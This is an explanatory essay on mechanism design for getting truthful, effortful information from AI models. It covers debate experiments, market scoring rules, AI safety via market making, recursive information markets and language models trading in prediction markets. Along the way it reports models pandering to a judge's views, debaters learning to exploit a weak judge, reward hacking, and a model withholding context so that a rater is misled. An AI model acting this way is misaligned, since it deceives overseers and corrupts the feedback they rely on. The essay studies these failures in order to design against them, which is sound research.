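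Models may also prefer to argue for what a judge already thinks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models about 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Before a debate, a model read a description of a judge likely to disagree with it, then chose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's likely side over the one they had supported earlier.

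Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective, judged the debates and found the models more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. This somewhat supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the debates were about moral dilemmas, which have no answer key, so the experiment tested sincerity rather than truth. When another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance. Rewarding well-written arguments could therefore favour the side the debater does not believe.

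When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker, who could answer the first without facing a reply. Taking turns saves money in Beniers and colleagues' model, but an AI debate that uses it has to correct for this advantage, for instance by running each debate twice with the speaking order reversed.

Carro and colleagues review other recent work that used debate to train models. In one experiment they describe, training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend) compared with ordinary feedback from an AI model. Li, Xun and colleagues mention a debate-like method already in large-scale use for mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

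Of the experiments described here, only Hoppe and Kusterer's directly measured whether people chose to make an effort, and it involved no AI. Both studies by Carro and colleagues measured accuracy or persuasiveness in debates with a fixed number of turns, so we cannot tell from them whether debate makes a model investigate more. The agent score difference compares rewards for true and false answers without measuring how much work went into them.

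Hoppe and Kusterer's design would be easy to adapt to AI models. In one group, each model would investigate both sides of a question alone, and in the other, models would work in pairs and investigate one side each. Every search would reduce the reward by a fixed amount. Researchers could then count each group's searches and check how many produced genuine evidence and how many produced only arguments that persuaded the judge.

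## Markets that pay for new information

A market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003, rewards a fact only once even if ten forecasters find it, whereas an ordinary scoring rule would reward all ten. The forecasters, called traders, take turns reporting a probability, which becomes the market's new price. Neyman explains that once the answer is known, each trader earns the score of the price they set minus the score of the previous price. A trader who has nothing to add can leave the price unchanged and earn nothing.

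The best-known version uses the logarithmic rule. A trader who moves the price of "yes" from r₀ to r₁ earns

b ln(r₁/r₀) if the answer is yes
b ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀)) if the answer is no,

where b sets the size of the payments. Suppose b is £100, the price is 50%, and a careful read moves a checker's belief to 80%. If the checker raises the price to 80%, they gain £47 if the answer is yes and lose £92 if it is no, for an average gain of £19. The checker can't change the old price, so subtracting its score doesn't affect which report is best. For a trader who reports only once, the rule is therefore still proper.

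The designer's total cost depends only on the first and last prices, because each trader's new price is the next trader's old one, so the intermediate prices cancel. In a yes-or-no market that opens at 50%, the designer can lose at most b ln 2, or £69 here, however many people trade. If the market opens at 10%, the limit is £230 when the answer is yes and £11 when it is no. Traders who always settled the question would then share £33 on average, so this market also gives a weaker incentive when flaws are rare.

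### When searching does not pay

The designer saves money by paying for each fact only once, but a trader may then search for a fact and earn nothing. Suppose two traders can each look for the same document, which would move the price from 50% to either 80% or 20%. The first to trade on it earns £19 on average, and the second earns nothing. If both search and each is equally likely to be first, each expects to earn £9.64.

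If the search costs £15, neither checker wants to search when the other is sure to. In the equilibrium where both behave the same way, each searches 44% of the time. Both find the document 20% of the time, which wastes one search, and neither searches 31% of the time. An ordinary logarithmic score of the same size would get both checkers to search every time, but the designer would pay for the document twice.

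A second read keeps some of its value if the second checker reads the answer separately and makes independent mistakes. It earns £12.65 on average after the first read has moved the price, but this is still less than its £15 cost, so the market would produce only one read.

In an ordinary financial market, traders' profits come from one another instead of from a designer. The economists Grossman and Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information if information is costly. If they did, traders who had done no research could infer the results from prices and do just as well as those who had paid for research. Nobody would then do any research, and prices would have no information to reflect. Prices can therefore reflect only part of what traders could find out, because traders will only do research if they can profit from the rest.

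A market scoring rule eases this problem, since the designer pays the first trader for moving the price before anyone can copy the result. It does not help a trader who arrives after others have extracted the same information. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible example from the stock market. GPT-4 could predict returns from company news, but its predictions lost value as more traders adopted language models.

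Another problem arises when clues are useless on their own. Suppose the answer is "yes" exactly when two hidden coins show different faces, a pattern that computer scientists call XOR. One trader can look at the first coin and another at the second. The first trader still thinks "yes" has a 50% chance after looking, so they leave the price alone and earn nothing. The second trader can't work out the first coin's face from the unchanged price, so they can't profit either. If each look costs £20, neither trader will pay for one, although a single trader who looked at both coins would spend £40 and earn £69.

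The problem can also occur when each clue has some value. Suppose a system works only if three independent parts all work, and each part has an even chance of working. The market opens at 12.5%. If three traders inspect one part each and trade in turn, they earn £9.56, £10.79 and £17.33 on average. If each inspection costs £10, the first trader refuses to inspect, even though the three inspections together are worth £37.68 and cost £30.

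Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call clues complements if knowing some makes the others more valuable, and substitutes if it makes them less valuable. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a cloudy sky and a barometer reading are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is much more likely when the two are close together. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) defines the terms more simply, calling clues complements if they are independent, as the two coins are, and substitutes if they are independent given the outcome, as the checkers' mistakes are.

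The distinction also affects when people trade. Chen and Waggoner prove that traders with substitutes rush to trade, because their information would lose value as others trade. Traders with complements wait as long as possible, because their information gains value as others reveal theirs. Chen and Waggoner also find that it is generally impossible to choose a scoring rule that turns any set of clues into substitutes. With complements, it may be better to give one forecaster all the clues, or to pay for the first searches directly.

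### Markets without an answer

All these payments depend on someone eventually learning the answer. In 2023, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed self-resolving markets for questions whose answers may never be known. The market closes with some probability after each report, and traders are scored against the final price instead of the answer. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because too little evidence arrives after their reports to score them. Traders do not know in advance when the market will close, so each has some reason to investigate.

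If the final price is q, a trader who moved the price from r₀ to r₁ earns

b[q ln(r₁/r₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀))].

A checker who puts the probability at 80% expects the final price to average 80%, provided that later traders are honest and take the checker's evidence into account. Reporting 80% then earns the checker £19 on average, the same as if the true answer settled the market.

However, the checker's own report influences the final price. Suppose the checker reports 95% instead, and later traders assume the report is honest. If only one more trader reads the answer with the same 80% accuracy, the checker earns about £45 on average by exaggerating. If many do, their evidence outweighs the false report, and the checker earns only £5. If nobody else reads the answer, the checker can claim to be certain and collect the full £69 without reading it. As in peer prediction, the incentive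 to investigate depends on other people investigating.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a related method in 2020 called AI safety via market making. One model predicts what an overseer will think at the end of a discussion. A second model, the adversary, shows the overseer arguments and evidence, and is rewarded according to how much this changes the first model's prediction. Suppose the first model predicts that the overseer will consider a plan 90% likely to be safe, but the adversary can reveal a problem that lowers the prediction to 30%. Training teaches the first model to predict 30% from the start, after which the adversary gains nothing by revealing the problem.

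Unlike a debater, this adversary can argue in whichever direction the prediction is wrong. A misleading argument earns nothing if the first model predicts that a later argument will refute it. But if finding the refutation takes more effort than the resulting change in the prediction is worth to the adversary, the misleading argument goes unrefuted. The method also targets the overseer's final view, which may differ from the truth if the adversary finds a persuasive falsehood that nobody can refute.

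### Context that a seller would rather withhold

A buyer can't judge a piece of information without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, deals with this by having a language model inspect the information and decide whether to buy it for the user. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that inspection is not enough, because the buyer may still lack context that the seller has.

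In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. A seller knows a claim that would raise this to 40%, and also knows some context that would bring it back down to 20%. The paper compares the gains in logarithmic score if the event happens, which are 1.39 for the claim alone and 0.69 for the claim with its context. If we average over both outcomes instead, the buyer's view differs even more from the true value:

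| What the seller reveals | Buyer's probability | Value in the buyer's view | Value given all the seller knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| The claim | 40% | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| The claim and its context | 20% | 0.044 | 0.044 |

A seller whose reward depends on the buyer's view will reveal only the claim, which leaves the buyer worse off than if they had learned nothing. The same incentive arises when a human rater scores a model's answer without knowing what the model left out. (The example assumes that the buyer draws no conclusion from the seller's silence. A buyer who knew that the seller had checked the context might guess that it was unfavourable.)

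One remedy is to let the inspecting model buy further information about what is being offered, such as a fact-check of the claim. But if the model uses each purchase only for the decision that prompted it, useful facts can get lost. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh imagine a buyer choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and another seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses this last fact only to judge the other offers, they won't remember it when choosing a meal, and will settle for rice instead of boiled legumes.

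Their recursive inspection protocol keeps all purchased information available:

1. The buyer describes a decision, and sellers offer relevant information at a price.
2. A language model inspects the offers. Before buying, it asks the market for information that would help it choose among them.
3. Another model inspects these new offers and can ask for help in the same way, down to a fixed depth.
4. The deepest model buys first. Each model above it then chooses with the help of everything bought further down.
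5. The buyer makes the original decision using all the purchased information.

Before seeing any offers, a buyer who reasons perfectly expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that uses only purchased information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a server that runs it and suggest uses such as product reviews and fact-checks of social media posts. But they consider the protocol unsuitable when sellers must do substantial work to produce the information, as in AI training, because it pays for knowledge that sellers already have.

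One proposal for training is a marginal-value reward. Several copies of a model add information one after another, until the next copy expects to gain nothing by adding more. After each addition, the designer records what the overseer would now decide. At the end, the overseer uses everything they have learned to estimate how much each addition improved the decision. Each copy earns that amount minus the price of its information.

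If both pieces of information are free, a copy that reveals only the claim in the example now earns −0.047 when another copy supplies the context, and the second copy earns 0.092 for correcting the overseer's belief. The first copy would instead earn 0.044 by revealing both facts at once. This scheme extends market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts. The number of copies has to be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward.

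In equilibrium, only the first copy provides information. It chooses the information that looks most valuable to the overseer among the information that no later copy can profitably add to. A later copy can't profit from a misleading addition if yet another copy would correct it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that this equilibrium can suppress the best information. In their example, an overseer gains 1 for choosing the right option and nothing for the wrong one. A cheap argument points to the right option, a cheap but misleading rebuttal undermines it, and answering the rebuttal costs 100. No copy will pay 100 to defend a gain of 1, so the first copy never makes the argument and the overseer picks the wrong option.

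They hope to prove that the overseer's loss cannot exceed the cost of defending the right information. That guarantee would be useless in this example, because the cost is 100 times the possible loss. It would be more useful where a model can answer misleading objections with little effort.

### Language models as traders

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified form of market making on 16 language models. One copy of a model gave an answer, its reasons and a probability. A second copy then wrote an argument intended to change that probability as much as possible. The two copies repeated this until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another or the first copy had made ten judgements.

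The effect on accuracy varied by model family. Averaged over each family, the changes in percentage points on five sets of questions were:

| Questions | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday moral dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Basic moral judgements | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
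| Fairness and justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Mid-sized models tended to gain the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that these models are capable enough to use the arguments but still uncertain enough to change their answers. They also report up to 8% higher accuracy than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger improvement over its own baseline.

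The gain is measured against the model's first answer, so part of it may come simply from letting the model reconsider. The experiment also left out the main incentive in Hubinger's proposal. Both models only followed instructions in a prompt, and nobody trained the first to predict its final view or rewarded the second for changing it. Gho and colleagues did not test deliberately deceptive traders or pair models of different abilities.

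Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether models can combine private information through a logarithmic market with a b of £100. Three traders started with £1,000 each and took turns. Each knew part of three yes-or-no signals, and together they always knew enough to work out the answer. Galanis ran 3,500 markets in January 2026 with eight models, and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the truth:

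| The answer is "yes" if | Actual signals | Each trader sees | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two signals are "yes" | Three "yes" | One signal | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| All three are "yes" | Two "yes", one "no" | One signal | 86.8% | 100% |
| All three are "yes" | Three "yes" | One signal | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Exactly two are "yes" | Three "yes" | Two signals | 22.2% | 16.7% |

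(The January figures cover only markets in which the traders had not received a summary of earlier results.)

In the last case, traders must infer information from a price that does not move. The first trader sees two "yes" signals but can't tell whether the remaining one is also "yes", so they set the price at 50%. Everyone can then infer that the first trader did not see two "no" signals, because the price would have been 0. The second trader also sees two "yes" signals and leaves the price at 50%. If the third signal had been "no", the second trader would have worked out that exactly two were "yes" and raised the price to 100%. The third trader can therefore conclude that all three signals are "yes" and lower the price to 0.

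With perfect reasoning and an opening price of 50%, the first two traders earn nothing and the third earns £69. As with the two coins, all the money here goes to the trader who supplies the last piece of information. With other signals, the first two traders could have profited too, for instance by moving the price to 0 after seeing two "no" signals. Galanis gave the traders their signals for free, so the experiment did not test whether they would have paid for them.

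The newer models did not solve this puzzle more often, but their errors were less extreme. The share of markets with almost completely wrong final prices fell from 30.3% for all the January teams to 10.4% for the April teams, while the share with final prices close to 50% rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. This could limit traders' losses, but an overseer still learns nothing from a price close to 50%.

In the first half of the January markets, traders lost £46 each on average, whereas perfect reasoning would have earned them £25. More capable models earned more, but their profits fell as their opponents became more capable. A trader who expected the average loss would do better not to trade, and would not pay for information first.

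Some markets allowed public comments, but these did not make prices more accurate. Public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for the traders' private notes. A trader who expects to trade again has a reason to keep information private. But the first two traders did not become much more open on their last turns, when they no longer had that reason, so the models were probably not following a careful strategy.

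In a November 2026 simulation, Chen, Peng and colleagues studied a market that pays separately for evidence. Each simulated world offered up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would be released within 12 days. A monitor searched for news about each release, and the designer paid it either for every report it posted or only for new, independent evidence. When paid per report, the monitor also posted repeats of news it had already found.

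In the simulation, paying per report raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per world, with increases in 34 of 40 worlds. The number rose because reviewers spent effort on repeated reports instead of on settling contracts. The paper describes this result as "largely by construction", since the simulation assumed that the monitor would post repeats and that reviewers would have to process them. The result shows how rewarding the volume of evidence can do harm, but not how often this would happen in a real market.

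The researchers also wrote up the evidence from six of these worlds as news items, 481 independent and 992 repeats, and gave them to two Claude models. The repeats hardly affected the models' forecasts. Sonnet's average squared error rose from 0.139 to 0.145, and the smaller Haiku 4.5's fell from 0.151 to 0.150. Language models may therefore be better at recognising repeats than the simulation assumed. Even so, traders represented by Sonnet earned 12.5 more than those represented by Haiku when the designer paid only for new evidence, but just 2.9 more when it paid per report. The experiment did not establish why the stronger model's advantage shrank.

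### Prizes for the best forecasters

Forecasting platforms often rank people by accuracy and give prizes to the top few. Such a contest can reward dishonesty even if its underlying score is proper. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five questions and 30 other participants. One forecaster knew the true probability of each possible outcome. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two.

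Distorting a forecast helps a forecaster win because honest forecasts often resemble everyone else's and so rarely win. An unusual forecast usually lowers the score but occasionally puts the forecaster far ahead, and when only the top three win prizes, finishing last is no worse than finishing fourth. In the simulations, the incentive to distort became much weaker after about ten questions, because luck on a single question mattered less. A developer who trains a model only on its highest-scoring answers creates a similar incentive, as in the earlier example of a 0.95 cut-off.

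Contests can also reward people for doing no work, whereas a market scoring rule pays nothing for copying the current price. Suppose a platform scores each forecaster by how far their squared error falls below the average of the other forecasters' squared errors. If two people forecast 20% and 60%, a third can copy their average of 40% without reading the question. The copier's squared error is 0.36 if the answer is yes and 0.16 if it is no, compared with averages of 0.40 and 0.20 for the other two. Copying therefore gains 0.04 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average never does worse than skipping the question under this type of score.

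Small changes to a proper score can introduce errors too. Some platforms averaged a forecaster's squared error over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it does not, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports r during those weeks therefore has an expected penalty of

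0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best to report about 74%. Forecasters would therefore badly exaggerate early warnings about sudden events.

Ranking people against each other also discourages them from sharing what they find, because any improvement in a rival's forecast threatens their own rank. After low participation in the first round of a Metaculus contest on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers required each participant to post at least three comments. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less than before, especially in contests with money at stake, because it was better for them not to share. Half of the top ten commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast, although we don't know how much they would have shared without the rankings.

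Under a market scoring rule, traders who have finished trading lose nothing by explaining their evidence, because later trades cannot change their earnings. Before trading, they have an incentive to stay silent or even mislead others. In 2017, an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that the poll's creators wanted mainly to fool the press, but also to move the market. Anyone who knew the poll was unreliable could have profited by buying at the lower price, which would have helped correct the error.
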